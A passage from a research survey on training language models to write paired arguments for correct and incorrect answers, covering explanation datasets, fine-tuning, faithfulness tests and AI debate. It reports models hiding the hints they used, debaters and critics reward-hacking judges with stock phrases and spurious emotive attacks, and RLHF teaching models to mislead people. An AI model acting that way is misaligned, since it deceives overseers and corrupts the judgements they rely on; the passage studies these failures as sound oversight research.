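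School mathematics comes closer to what paired explanations need. *LookAlike* (2025) describes a check in which annotators read a question, a distractor and an explanation of why a student might choose it, then judged whether the explanation plausibly accounted for the mistake. For example, if the question is 1/2 + 1/3 and the distractor is 2/5, the explanation would be that the student added the numerators and then the denominators. A writer can turn this into an argument for 2/5 by presenting the mistake as the method: "Add the numerators to get 2 and the denominators to get 5." This might convince someone inclined to make the same mistake.

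| Dataset | Size | Writers | Incorrect options | Evidence | Known faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E | 8,560 or 10,962 questions | Crowdworkers | A few refutations | Highlighted words in the question | Copied, empty and nonsensical explanations |
| e-SNLI | About 569,000 sentence pairs | Crowdworkers | No separate explanation | Highlighted words in the sentences | Some explanations repeat the input |
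| *MedMCQA* | Over 194,000 questions | Experts | No separate explanation required | Medical knowledge | Sviridova and colleagues report doubts about its use as a reference standard |
| ECQA | 10,962 questions | Annotators at a firm | Refutations | General knowledge | Weak refutations, some arguable questions |
| SemEval-2020 Task 4 | 11,997 statements | Crowdworkers | Refutations | General knowledge | Negative words hint at the correct reason |
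| RULE | 3,828 explanations after checking | Crowdworkers | Refutations | Reasoning about a short passage | One in five explanations failed a check |
| CasiMedicos | 622 cases | Volunteer doctors | Refutations in some cases | Findings from the case, medical knowledge | Uneven coverage, questions that ask for the false statement |
| Parrish and colleagues' pairs | 1,472 pairs | Freelancers | Argument for one incorrect option | Quotations from the story | Quotations out of context, some ambiguous questions |

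### Asking a model for both arguments

Language models already write explanations that cover every option. *QVAC Genesis III* (2026), a corpus of model-written science and mathematics text, uses prompts that give the model a question and its correct answer and require it to analyse the correct option first, then each incorrect one. The analyses of the incorrect options are again refutations, and the fixed order reveals which option is correct.

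To get paired arguments, a researcher can send a separate prompt for each option and leave out which one is correct. For the freezer question, both prompts would contain the whole manual, the question and the two options. One would end like this:

> Argue that the answer is "four hours". Use at most 500 characters. Support your argument with one to three passages copied word for word from the manual, each at most 250 characters long. Do not say whether you agree.

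The other prompt would be identical except that it names "24 hours". The limits are the same as for Parrish and colleagues' freelancers, and again neither argument can be written in response to the other, so the human and model-written pairs would be comparable. Models could do most of the writing, but the larger expense of finding suitable questions would remain.

Models seem quite willing to argue against their own views. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested four models on moral dilemmas and matters of opinion. They asked each model for its view five times and again in different words, and kept the 145 of 300 questions on which every model was consistent. The models then chose a side to defend before a judge whose description suggested the opposite view to theirs, and they tended to choose the judge's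 side.

The judge, a weaker model, found models more persuasive when they defended their own view. But when GPT-5 compared two arguments by the same model on the same question, it tended to prefer the one that went against the arguing model's view, particularly for clarity and relevance. These questions have no correct answers, so the experiment cannot show whether true arguments are more persuasive than false ones. It still suggests recording a model's own answer before requesting a pair of arguments, so that researchers can separate the effect of an argument being true from the effect of the model believing it.

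For *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 two-option questions that do have correct answers, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and prompted a model to argue for an assigned answer in conversation. The model persuaded people of false answers more often than chance, and arguing for the truth was an advantage only when people were already very confident. But the model struggled to defend some false answers coherently. The questions also favoured the false side, because the researchers had chosen ones that people find hard, and students got only 47% right in a trial run. A distractor for a question about a long document could be harder to defend, since the model also has to find passages that seem to support it.

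### Checking the pairs

A model may hedge, concede the point, or end up supporting the other option. In one reader study, covered later, both sides sometimes reached the same verdict. Kawabata and Sugawara checked their explanations by showing each one to another worker, who identified which of the four options it supported. Only 3,828 of 4,800 passed. For paired arguments, the checker should also say whether the text is for or against the option, because an argument against "four hours" is as clearly about that option as an argument for it.

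The checker should not see any sentence that states the answer, so that they have to judge the argument by its reasons. Alonso and colleagues used GPT-4 to hide phrases such as "this option is false" in the doctors' comments. On 80 documents, GPT-4 scored 0.85 on a measure where 1 is perfect. With two options, a checker who guesses will approve a bad argument half the time. If three checkers must agree and all of them guess, they will approve one bad argument in eight.

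Checking that quotations exist is easier. A program can search the source for each quotation, ignoring differences in spacing and line breaks, and reject any argument containing one it cannot find. It should also display the full sentence around each quotation, which would have exposed the missing half of the sentence about Si's reward in *Spaceman on a Spree*. The program would still accept the misleading sentence on page 7 of the freezer manual. Rejecting every misleading quotation would leave the false side with little to use, but showing the heading "Units delivered upright" beside this one would give the reader a fair chance to notice the problem.

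Model-written pairs need the same checks for length and wording clues as human-written ones. Wang and colleagues asked for reasons of similar length, but in their test set the correct reasons averaged 8.09 words and the incorrect ones 7.29. In the training set, words such as "not" and "cannot" were about three times as common in correct reasons as in incorrect ones.

Researchers can count such words, and the classifier test from the previous section can catch subtler clues. On 1,000 unseen pairs, a classifier that has learned nothing will score between about 47% and 53% in 95% of tests. A score of 55% would therefore suggest a clue in the writing, though the classifier could also be picking up on less plausible claims in the false arguments.

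Researchers can find weak arguments for wrong answers by having a second model read the arguments for both sides, without the source, and choose an answer. The model should first answer the question without any arguments, since it may already know the answer. Researchers can also ask it whether it could write a better argument for the same option, as Parrish and colleagues asked their raters. Carro and colleagues found that the more persuasive arguments were not the ones rated higher for quality, so neither test can replace the other.

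Discarding every pair that the true side wins easily would make the truth look less persuasive than it is. Suppose the second model chooses correctly on 700 of 1,000 pairs, and the researchers discard the 300 on which it was correct and most confident. Its accuracy falls from 70% to 57% (400 of the remaining 700), although no argument has changed. It would be safer to request new drafts for both sides whenever either argument is weak, and to keep a random sample of unfiltered pairs for testing.

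## Training a model to explain an assigned answer

The simplest way to use a set of paired explanations is supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts the model to make a text that somebody wrote in response to an input more probable. Parrish and colleagues collected their arguments for this purpose but did not train a model on them. Most of the evidence on how well fine-tuning might work comes from systems that learned to explain answers to much shorter questions.

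### From a pair to a loss

Each pair becomes two training examples, which share a passage and a question but name different options. The freezer question would give these two:

| | First example | Second example |
|---|---|---|
| Passage (input) | All 60 pages of the manual | The same |
| Question (input) | How long must a freezer that was shipped on its side stand upright before use? | The same |
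| Assigned option (input) | Four hours | 24 hours |
| Argument (target) | The manual sets a wait of four hours before first use (#1). This freezer has never run, so the rule applies. Four hours gives the oil time to drain back into the compressor. | The manual has a separate rule for a unit that has lain on its side, and it requires 24 hours (#1). The four-hour rule comes under a heading that limits it to upright deliveries (#2). |
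| Snippets (target) | (1) "Let the unit stand for four hours before first use." | (1) "A unit that has lain on its side must stand for 24 hours." (2) "Units delivered upright" |

The input does not mark which option is correct. If it did, the model could learn to write differently for true and false options, and nobody could supply that mark once the system was in use.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Let *P* be the passage, *q* the question, *o* the assigned option, and *e*ₒ the explanation for it, made up of tokens *t*₁ to *t*ₙ. The log-probability of the whole explanation is a sum over its tokens:

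log p(eₒ | P, q, o) = Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | P, q, o, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

For a pair with correct option *a* and distractor *d*, training minimises the loss

L = − log p(eₐ | P, q, a) − log p(e_d | P, q, d).

Only tokens in the target count toward the loss, so the model learns to write arguments rather than manuals. A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds about 4.6. The training program calculates how each parameter affects the total, changes all the parameters slightly to reduce it, and moves on to the next pairs.

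Swapping *a* and *d* leaves the loss unchanged. Because the loss doesn't favour the correct answer, there is little in this training to make the model better at answering questions. The loss also gives the "24" in a quotation no more weight than a comma, so a program still has to check every quotation against the source. The model imitates its examples, so if the writers cut quotations short, it would learn to do the same.

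The order of the argument and the snippets in the training target also matters. A model that writes the argument first has to find snippets to fit claims it has already made, whereas copying out the snippets first lets it base the argument on them. Starting with the snippets seems safer, although the model can still pick misleading ones.

Parrish and colleagues' dataset would supply 2,944 examples, but these cover only 112 stories, about 26 examples per story. A fair test of the trained model has to use stories left out of training. Otherwise the model could repeat points from training arguments about the same plot.

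### Explaining before or after answering

Most earlier systems produced one answer and one explanation. For a question *x*, an answer *y* and an explanation *e*, a system that explains first follows

p(e | x) · p(y | x, e),

and a system that answers first follows

p(y | x) · p(e | x, y).

Asked about the freezer, the first system might write about draining oil and the sentence that mentions four hours, then conclude "four hours". The second would output "four hours" and then write the same text to support it. Neither system would show the technician a case for 24 hours. Training on pairs teaches the model only p(e | x, o). The option comes from outside the model, so a program can request an explanation for every option.

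Rajani and colleagues built CAGE, a system that generates an explanation before choosing an answer. They fine-tuned a GPT model on CoS-E to continue a prompt containing the question, its options and the words "commonsense says". A separate classifier then used the question and the generated explanation to choose an option. They also tried the reverse order, prompting the model with an answer followed by "because".

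Aggarwal and colleagues came closer to training a model to explain an assigned option. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on ECQA with a prompt that named one option and stated whether it was correct, using "is the answer because" or "is not the answer because". The model therefore learned to justify correct options and refute incorrect ones. Someone could request an argument for an incorrect option by leaving out the "not", but the model was trained to support only correct options.

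Aggarwal and colleagues trained GPT-2 in two steps, first to write single common-sense facts and then to write the facts that bear on a given option. They scored the output with F1, which combines the share of generated facts that match the annotators' with the share of the annotators' facts that the model produced. The two-step model scored 36.4, compared with 33.0 for a model trained without the first step. A similar first step, such as training on a larger set of ordinary justifications, might also help with a dataset as small as Parrish and colleagues'.

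They also built a system that looks facts up instead of writing them. It scored 49.7 on exact matches, against 25.6 for BM25, a standard keyword-search method, but the collection it searched included the annotators' facts for the test questions. When they removed those facts and added a large public collection, it scored 27.6 on a measure where the generator scored 36.4. Choosing snippets resembles the first, easier search, because the passage usually contains the text needed for the argument.

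*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* tests a system that does explain every option. A model called T5 wrote an explanation for each option, and a second model scored each option together with its explanation. Paired training uses the same conditional probability, that of an explanation given an option. However, the human explanations used to train the system came from CoS-E and e-SNLI, which explain only correct answers, so it had to support wrong options without having seen people do it.

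### Learning from the model's own explanations

In *STaR* (2022), Zelikman, Wu and colleagues avoided the need for a large set of human explanations. They gave ten worked examples to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and asked it to write an explanation and then an answer for each of thousands of questions. They kept the explanations that led to the correct answer, fine-tuned the original model on them, and used the improved model to write the next batch of explanations.

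This loop stalls on questions the model keeps getting wrong, because they yield no training examples. Zelikman and colleagues added a step they call rationalization. If the model fails on a question, they mark the correct option in the prompt and ask for an explanation again. They then remove the mark and train the model on the new explanation as if it had found the answer unaided.

Marking a wrong option instead would produce an argument for a distractor, but the last part of the procedure would have to change. In paired training, the input has to keep showing which option was assigned. Otherwise, the model would learn to give "four hours" as its answer.

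Their filter also works less well with fewer options, because a bad explanation is more likely to reach the right answer by luck. Suppose a model reasons soundly to the correct answer on 60% of questions and guesses on the rest. With five options, it guesses correctly on 8% of all questions, so 88% of the explanations that pass the filter are sound. With two options, it guesses correctly on 20%, and only 75% of the explanations that pass are sound. Zelikman and colleagues say that two-way decisions yield many poor explanations, and describe filtering them out as an open problem.

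Even explanations that led to correct answers had faults. Some contained facts related to the topic that did not support the answer, and others gave no reason beyond the claim that the answer had the property the question asked for. Crowdworkers were still 74% more likely to prefer the model's explanations to the human ones in CoS-E. Zelikman and colleagues take this as a sign of how hard it is to get good explanations from people, not as evidence that the model explains as well as a person.

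### Effects on the model's own accuracy

| System | Test | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAGE | CommonsenseQA, first version | 63.8% | 72.6% |
| CAGE | CommonsenseQA, second version | 56.7% | 55.7% |
| STaR | CommonsenseQA | 60.0% | 72.5% |
| STaR | School mathematics (GSM8K) | 5.8% | 10.7% |

CAGE's gain of almost nine points came on questions with three options and disappeared on the version with five. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* rebuilt the method with T5 and found no such gain. Across the four arrangements it tested, the largest changes in accuracy were drops of 0.47 points on e-SNLI's task and 2.10 on CommonsenseQA, and neither was statistically significant. The CommonsenseQA test had only about 1,000 questions, so it could have missed a gain of two or three points, but not one as large as CAGE's.

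Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, reviewed several studies that trained models to produce human-written explanations alongside their answers. None found that this improved the answers. Hase and Bansal instead had a model search the explanations of past examples and read the most relevant ones before answering a new question.

This worked very well on an artificial task. The model had to judge whether one number occurred more often than another in a sequence, and the explanations specified which numbers to count. With 5,000 explained examples, accuracy rose by about 37 points to over 98%, compared with 87% for 50,000 examples without explanations.

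On real data, the same method had no statistically significant effect. With the full training sets, accuracy went from 91.06% to 91.41% on e-SNLI, and from 88.29% to 88.59% on TACRED, where the task is to identify how two people or things in a sentence are related. On a similar task from SemEval, it went from 76.94% to 76.91%. Doubling the number of unexplained TACRED examples from 5,000 to 10,000 did produce a statistically significant gain, of 1.28 points.

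Hase and Bansal suggest that an explanation helps only if it gives the model information it could not easily infer from the question. For everyday facts and short sentences, a large model may already have the information in the explanation. Explanations might help more with a 60-page manual, because an argument identifies the few lines that matter. But Hase and Bansal gave the model explanations as input, so their experiment is only indirect evidence about models that learn to write them.

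In *Using Interactive Feedback to Improve the Accuracy and Explainability of Question Answering*, Li, Sharma and colleagues (2022) collected feedback on both good and bad answers. Crowdworkers rated a system's answers to questions about Covid-19 and explained what was right or wrong with each. A model trained on the ratings re-ordered the system's candidate answers, and its first choice was correct 66.59% of the time, up from 64.75%. A version that wrote an explanation before its rating did slightly worse than one that only gave the rating. The improvement therefore came from the ratings, although Li and colleagues suspect that learning to explain needed more data than they had.

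STaR is the clearest positive result. Unlike with paired arguments, the model writes its explanations before it answers, and training keeps only those that lead to the correct answer. Explaining a supplied answer accounts for part of the gain on CommonsenseQA, where accuracy was 68.8% without this step. The step made little difference in mathematics, where accuracy was 10.1% without it, perhaps because it produced only 0.5% of the training data there, compared with 8.5% for CommonsenseQA.

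The reasoning models of 2025 and 2026, which write out long working before they answer, take this approach much further. Zelikman and colleagues show that their loop approximates a form of reinforcement learning with the objective

J = Σᵢ E[1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ)],

where ŷᵢ is the model's answer to question *i*, yᵢ is the correct answer, and the term in brackets is 1 if they match and 0 if not. The developers of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, likewise rewarded correct final answers. Such training improves a model by selecting working that succeeds. Paired training deliberately includes arguments for answers that are wrong, so the success of reasoning models is no evidence that it would raise accuracy. It may still be useful to start from a reasoning model, which could search the manual for passages before it begins its argument.

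### Faithfulness

If a model's own answer is "four hours", only its argument for four hours could be faithful, and nothing in the training makes that argument faithful. The model would receive the same prompt and could write the same argument if its own answer were "24 hours".

Hase and Bansal's review adds to this doubt. They find it surprising, and possibly concerning, that a model can learn to write coherent explanations without any effect on how well it answers. This would be less surprising if the two abilities were largely separate, but then a fluent explanation would be weak evidence of how the model reached its answer.

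*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* offers a partial test. An observer, usually another model, tries to predict a system's answer from the question alone and then from the question with the system's explanation. If the explanation carries real information about the system's behaviour, the second prediction should be right more often. But an explanation can also help by simply stating the answer. The test therefore separates explanations from which the observer can guess the answer without seeing the question ("leaking" ones) from the rest, computes the improvement in each group, and averages the two:

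LAS = ½ (LAS₀ + LAS₁)

Suppose leaking explanations raise the observer's accuracy from 85% to 95%, while non-leaking explanations lower it from 55% to 50%. The score is the average of +10 and −5, or 2.5, regardless of how many explanations are in each group.

On CommonsenseQA, the system that explained every option scored 10.3, the rebuilt CAGE scored 3.8, and human explanations of human answers scored 14.7. Two systems that learned to answer and explain as parallel tasks scored below zero, meaning their explanations made the observer worse at predicting their answers. Explanations written for a given option thus seem to help an observer more than those written before any option is chosen.

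This is weaker than faithfulness, because an explanation can help someone predict an answer without describing what caused it. The observer also saw only one explanation, but a reader of a pair sees one for each option and can't tell from the conclusions which answer the model prefers. To adapt the test, researchers could show an observer both explanations and ask which option the model would choose by itself.

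People's impressions are a poor substitute for such a test. In 902 ratings by crowdworkers, an explanation's rated quality had no clear relation to its score. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation revealed the answer.

Other researchers test faithfulness by adding something to the prompt that could sway the model's answer, then checking whether the model's explanation mentions it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 reason through multiple-choice questions. In some prompts the user suggested a wrong answer, and in others the correct option in every worked example was (A). These changes lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points, but only one of the 426 explanations that supported the biased answers mentioned the bias.

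Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) repeated this kind of test on reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours a certain option, and looked at cases where the hint made the model switch to the hinted answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised the rate at first, but the rate soon levelled off far below 100%.

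In both studies the models wrote their reasoning before answering, so it could at least have influenced the answer. There is less reason to think an argument for an assigned option is faithful, since the option is fixed before the model starts writing.

### Evidence that a judge can check

One reply, in line with Fok and Weld's argument, is that a judge needs evidence to check, not the model's reasons. If page 41 requires 24 hours for a freezer that has lain on its side, that answers the question regardless of why the model quoted it.

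Parrish and colleagues' experiment gives this reply some support, because the snippets in it came from writers who had been told which option to defend. On questions whose distractor met both selection rules, judges who had only the story and 90 seconds to search it chose correctly 68.0% of the time. Judges who also had the snippets scored 73.3%, and those who had both the snippets and the arguments scored 71.7%. The pattern was stronger on questions where only the untimed readers had picked the distractor, with scores of 62.5%, 72.3% and 67.7% respectively. Quotations chosen to defend an assigned answer can therefore help judges, even though half of them support a wrong answer, but adding the arguments brought no further gain.

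People chose these quotations, and a model might choose worse ones. The reply also assumes that the judge can check the model's claims. A judge with no time to search the alien-ship story cannot confirm that it never mentions bounty hunters, and a patient may be unable to assess a claim about a drug interaction. In such cases, it would help to know whether the model itself relies on the claim or produced it only because it had to defend that side.

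If the system displays "four hours" as its answer with the argument for four hours underneath, most readers will assume the argument is why the system chose that answer. Headings such as "The case for four hours" and "The case for 24 hours" don't imply this. A system that also shows its own answer should keep it separate from both arguments and tell the reader that it would have argued for either option on request.

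## Rewarding explanations that convince a judge

Fine-tuning on human arguments teaches a model to imitate the freelancers who wrote them, including their cut-off quotations. Alternatively, the model can write its own arguments and be rewarded for those that convince a judge. A program asks the model to argue for each option, shows both arguments to the judge, and records the probability that the judge gives each option. In the freezer example, if the judge gives "24 hours" a probability of 0.7, the argument for 24 hours gets a reward of 0.7 and the argument for four hours gets 0.3. Training then makes the model more likely to write arguments like those with higher rewards.

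For a question *q* with correct option *a*, distractor *d* and arguments eₐ and e_d, the rewards are

r(eₐ) = p(judge picks a | q, eₐ, e_d)

r(e_d) = 1 − r(eₐ).

Neither reward depends on which option is correct, so training doesn't require an answer key. The judge is usually another model, because people could not supply the thousands of judgements that a training run needs.

### Choosing quotations that convince a model

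Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models*, tried this idea with quotations alone. They first trained a judge model to answer multiple-choice questions about short passages. They then assigned an agent to each option. The agent for option *i* looks for the set of sentences *E* from the passage *S* that makes the judge most confident in *i* when the judge reads those sentences instead of the passage:

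Eᵢ = argmax p(i | E, q, options), over all E ⊆ S.

Testing every possible set of sentences would have taken too long, so each agent added one sentence at a time, choosing the one that most raised the judge's probability for its assigned option. Some agents found this sentence by trying each one on the judge. Others were copies of a single network that had learned to predict the judge's reaction, and each copy took its assigned option as an extra input.

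The questions came from RACE and DREAM, two collections of English exams for students in China, in which teachers had written plausible wrong options. To see whether the evidence also convinced people, Perez and colleagues showed them a question, its options and one sentence an agent had chosen to support one option. On RACE, which has four options per question, people picked the correct option 52.5% of the time with no sentence and 74.6% of the time with a sentence the best learned agent had chosen for it. They picked a given wrong option 15.8% of the time with no sentence and 31.1% of the time with a sentence the agent had chosen for it. Sentences chosen by human annotators did about as well, at 75.1% for correct options and 30.4% for wrong ones, although the agent had learned from a judge that answered only 65.4% of RACE questions correctly.

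Perez and colleagues then showed people the sentences that competing agents had chosen to support each option. On RACE, people read an average of 3.3 sentences instead of 18.2. With the best agents' sentences, they answered 73.2% of questions correctly, compared with 82.3% when they read the full passage. But sentences chosen only for their similarity to the question gave 69.7% accuracy, so choosing sentences to support particular options added at most a few points.

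On DREAM, the choice of judge made a larger difference. Two agents searched for sentences in the same way, one querying a smaller judge model and the other a larger one:

| Judge that the agent queried | People chose the agent's option | When it was correct | When it was wrong | People's accuracy with sentences for every option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller (BERT-base) | 50.5% | 82.5% | 34.6% | 83.8% |
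| Larger (BERT-large) | 52.3% | 79.4% | 38.7% | 75.0% |

People were less accurate with the agent that convinced them more often. Perez and colleagues attribute this to the second agent being better at supporting wrong answers and worse at supporting right ones, as the middle columns show. The test covered only 100 questions, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

### When more persuasive arguments help

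A simple model shows when this kind of training should help. Let *t* be the strength of the argument for the true answer and *f* the strength of the argument for the false one, and suppose that the judge picks the truth with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(t − f))).

Suppose that *t* − *f* is 0.5 before training. Two training runs might then go as follows:

| | Added to t | Added to f | t − f | Judge picks the truth |
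|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 0.5 | 62% |
| First run | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 71% |
| Second run | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 52% |

Both runs make the model more persuasive for both right and wrong answers, and by the same total amount. The first run helps the judge, but the second leaves the judge close to guessing. The judge's accuracy depends only on the difference between the two strengths, so adding 5 to both would not change it.

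The model gains as much from improving a false argument as from improving a true one, because a small increase in *t* raises *p* by p(1 − p) times that increase, and an equal increase in *f* lowers *p* by the same amount. Whether *p* rises or falls during training therefore depends on how much each kind of argument can improve. The text usually supports a true answer more than a false one, which should help *t* in the long run. But a model that starts out defending false answers badly has more to learn about defending them.

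Under the formula, most of the gap in the RACE results, 74.6% for a correct option against 31.1% for a wrong one, seems to have come from the questions rather than the evidence. People already favoured the correct options before they read anything. Strengths in the formula are in log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and on that scale the agent's sentence added about 0.98 for a correct option and 0.88 for a wrong one. This comparison is rough, because people saw one sentence at a time and had four options.

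### Training a language model to write the arguments

Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, came closest to training a model on paired explanations in this way. The questions came from QuALITY, each cut down to two options, and the judge could not see the story. A version of Claude 2 wrote an argument for each option without seeing the other argument. A program checked each quotation in the arguments against the story and labelled it verified or unverified, and the judge was told to trust only the verified ones.

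The reward for an argument was the judge's logit for the option it supported minus the logit for the other option. A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible output before converting scores into probabilities. In the formula above, this reward is *t* − *f* for the true side and *f* − *t* for the false side.

Training made the arguments more persuasive. Later versions of the debater had higher Elo ratings, which measure a player's strength by wins and losses against other players. Choosing the best of several arguments raised the ratings further. But when both sides were equally strong, the debater's rating was not strongly related to the judge's accuracy, so *t* and *f* in the formula seem to have risen together.

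Radhakrishnan also trained the judge on the correct answers to 1,586 questions while the debater was learning. On 500 other questions, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. These figures average over debaters of different strengths, so the gain came from a better judge. A "blind" judge that saw only the question and the two options scored 67.2% before training and 67.0% after. The arguments added about 6 points at first and 11 at the end. The high blind score shows that a judge can still often guess the answer to a two-option QuALITY question from the question and options alone.

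### Selecting the most persuasive argument

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found a clearer benefit without changing any debater's parameters. Their strongest debaters wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second model that had not read the story chose the version most likely to persuade the judge. This best-of-16 selection imitates the effect of training, but it can only choose among arguments the model would already write.

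They also used QuALITY, but kept only hard questions on which every untimed reader had chosen the correct answer and called the question unambiguous. This removed many of the doubtful questions found in the earlier data. Two copies of a model debated for three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument. The copies wrote at the same time within each round and could read each other's earlier arguments. A program verified the quotations, as in Anthropic's experiments. In the consultancy condition, the judge could ask the adviser questions.

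| Judge without the story | Question and options only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

To test the effect of persuasiveness, Khan and colleagues ran a tournament among 20 debaters, which they made from four models by varying how many drafts each one wrote or revised. They calculated ratings from

p(player 1 wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)),

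where E₁ and E₂ are the players' Elo ratings. This is the formula from the previous section of the argument on another scale, with 100 Elo points equal to a strength difference of about 0.58. They then calculated separate ratings for each debater when it defended correct and incorrect answers. Debaters were more persuasive on the correct side, and this advantage grew as their overall rating rose. When copies of the same debater argued against each other, judges were more accurate with the more persuasive ones.

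In consultancy, by contrast, selecting more persuasive arguments made the judge less accurate, because it helped incorrect consultants more than correct ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that earlier training had already made the models good at defending correct answers and poor at defending incorrect ones, so the incorrect consultants had more room to improve. Rewarding persuasiveness could likewise help the false explanation in a pair more than the true one if nothing in the true one exposes the false one's faults.

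People's judgements support the main result. Khan and colleagues recruited 30 judges and kept the 21 who agreed best with one another and best explained their decisions, without using the answer key. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, whether they only read a finished transcript or could also question the models. Being able to ask questions made no difference to accuracy in debate. Judges also stated their confidence, and those who read debates were somewhat underconfident. On finished debates, discarding judgements made with less than 75% confidence left 65% of the questions, and accuracy on these was 94%.

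When people chose the wrong answer after a debate, the most common reason was a weak argument from the correct side, usually with badly chosen quotations. So the problem was more often a low *t* than a high *f*, and better training might correct it.

Khan and colleagues ran two further tests that bear on paired explanations. In the first, a model judge was most accurate when it saw only the debaters' quotations, less accurate with quotations and arguments, and least accurate with arguments alone. This fits Parrish and colleagues' finding that adding arguments to snippets did not help judges. In the second, model judges did best after one or two rounds of debate, so a single round, in which neither side has seen the other's argument, may lose little accuracy. But the second test did not include people, who might make better use of a reply than those models did.

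Their results depend on the verified quotations. Without them, a debater could invent a story in which its answer was correct, and the judge would have no way to find out. The debaters' training had also inclined them to honesty. They often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer, and the researchers had to adjust the instructions to reduce this. A model without that inclination might defend false answers better.

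### Training debaters against each other

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, by Arnesen, Rein and Michael, reports the effects of updating the debater's parameters. The debater, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, first learned from transcripts of debates by people and by GPT-4, then improved by debating copies of itself about QuALITY stories that the judge could not read. Each side made an opening speech and then a second speech responding to the other side's opening.

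The method starts with two versions of a speech for the same side of the same question. The reward *r* of each version is the confidence that the judge is likely to have in that side at the end of the debate. A common form of training on such comparisons records only which version was better. Arnesen and colleagues also used the size of the difference, by setting a target probability that the first version is better:

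P(y₀ ≻ y₁) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ(r₀ − r₁))),

where γ controls how much a given difference counts. With γ = 5, rewards of 0.8 and 0.6 give a target of 73%, while rewards of 0.61 and 0.60 give 51%. The model thus learns a lot from a clear difference and very little from a negligible one.

They compared rewards based on the judge's confidence, its logarithm and its logit. Plain confidence worked slightly better than the other two, which produced models that won 41% and 42% of their debates against the model trained with plain confidence. One possible reason is that the logit keeps rising steeply as the judge approaches certainty, so it rewards the model for improving arguments that have already won.

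Judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points over the course of debate training, but it did not rise when consultants were trained to persuade the judge without an opponent. Showing the judge two consultancies side by side, as paired explanations, closed most of the accuracy gap between ordinary consultancy and debate, so the judge gained a lot just from seeing a case for each side. But more skilful consultants still did not make the judge more accurate.

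That result leaves open whether training on pairs would help, because the consultants were rewarded by a judge who saw no opposing argument. They had no reason to choose evidence that would stay convincing next to the other side's. Radhakrishnan's debaters did have that reason, since the judge always saw both arguments, but their skill did not clearly improve accuracy either. The two experiments that found a benefit from greater skill both let debaters respond to each other. For arguments written independently, there is good evidence that a pair is better than a single argument, but little evidence that training improves the pair further.

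Kirchner and colleagues (2024) used the answer key to tie rewards more directly to correctness. A helpful prover earns a reward for correct solutions that convince a verifier, and a deceptive prover earns one for incorrect solutions that convince it. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. Each prover needs to be told which role to play, unlike a model that writes paired explanations.

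### Exploiting the judge

A model can also earn a high reward with an explanation that sways the judge for no good reason. This is a form of *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Perez and colleagues may have seen a mild case on RACE, where agents that searched for the sentence with the greatest effect on the judge convinced people 38.4% of the time, compared with 42.0% for agents that had learned to predict the judge. The search probably turned up some sentences that swayed this judge but looked irrelevant to people.

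In Anthropic's early experiments, the debater found a stock opening that helped it convince the judge of wrong answers. It said that the correct option might seem right at first glance, but that a closer look favoured the other one. It stopped doing this once the judge was being trained too.

Human judges are vulnerable to the same problem. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) describe how training on human approval led to convincing but factually flawed answers. Arnesen and colleagues regard consultancy as a simplified version of such training.

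A second judge may not catch the problem. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained with judges that reason before they decide also got high scores from a stronger judge, which the researchers used as the standard. The models did this by writing adversarial outputs, which also scored well on Arena-Hard, a common benchmark in which a model does the judging.

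Under the strength formula, pairing explanations gives some protection against confident wording. Suppose a judge accepts a single false explanation half the time. If confident wording adds 2.0 to its strength, the judge will accept it 88% of the time. If the judge instead reads two explanations that both use confident wording, the 2.0 cancels and *t* − *f* stays the same.

This protection fails if a trick helps one side more than the other. For example, a confident tone might help a false argument more by hiding its lack of evidence. The protection also fails if tricks distract the judge from the evidence, because the true side's advantage then shrinks toward zero even when both sides use the tricks equally well.

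### Training a critic alongside the model

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an opponent can prevent this kind of exploitation. One model plays two roles. As the generator, it writes a solution to a mathematics problem and gives a final answer. As the critic, it argues that the solution is wrong. A weaker judge model reads the solution and the critique, then votes eight times on whether the answer is correct. If six votes favour the generator, the generator's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25.

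It was not obvious that this would work. Kenton and colleagues discuss a concurrent experiment on easier mathematics problems. The generator became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit a weaker judge with spurious criticisms, attacking correct and incorrect solutions alike in strong, emotive language. In a longer version of the debate, it agreed with the solution at first, then condemned it in the last turn, when the generator could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

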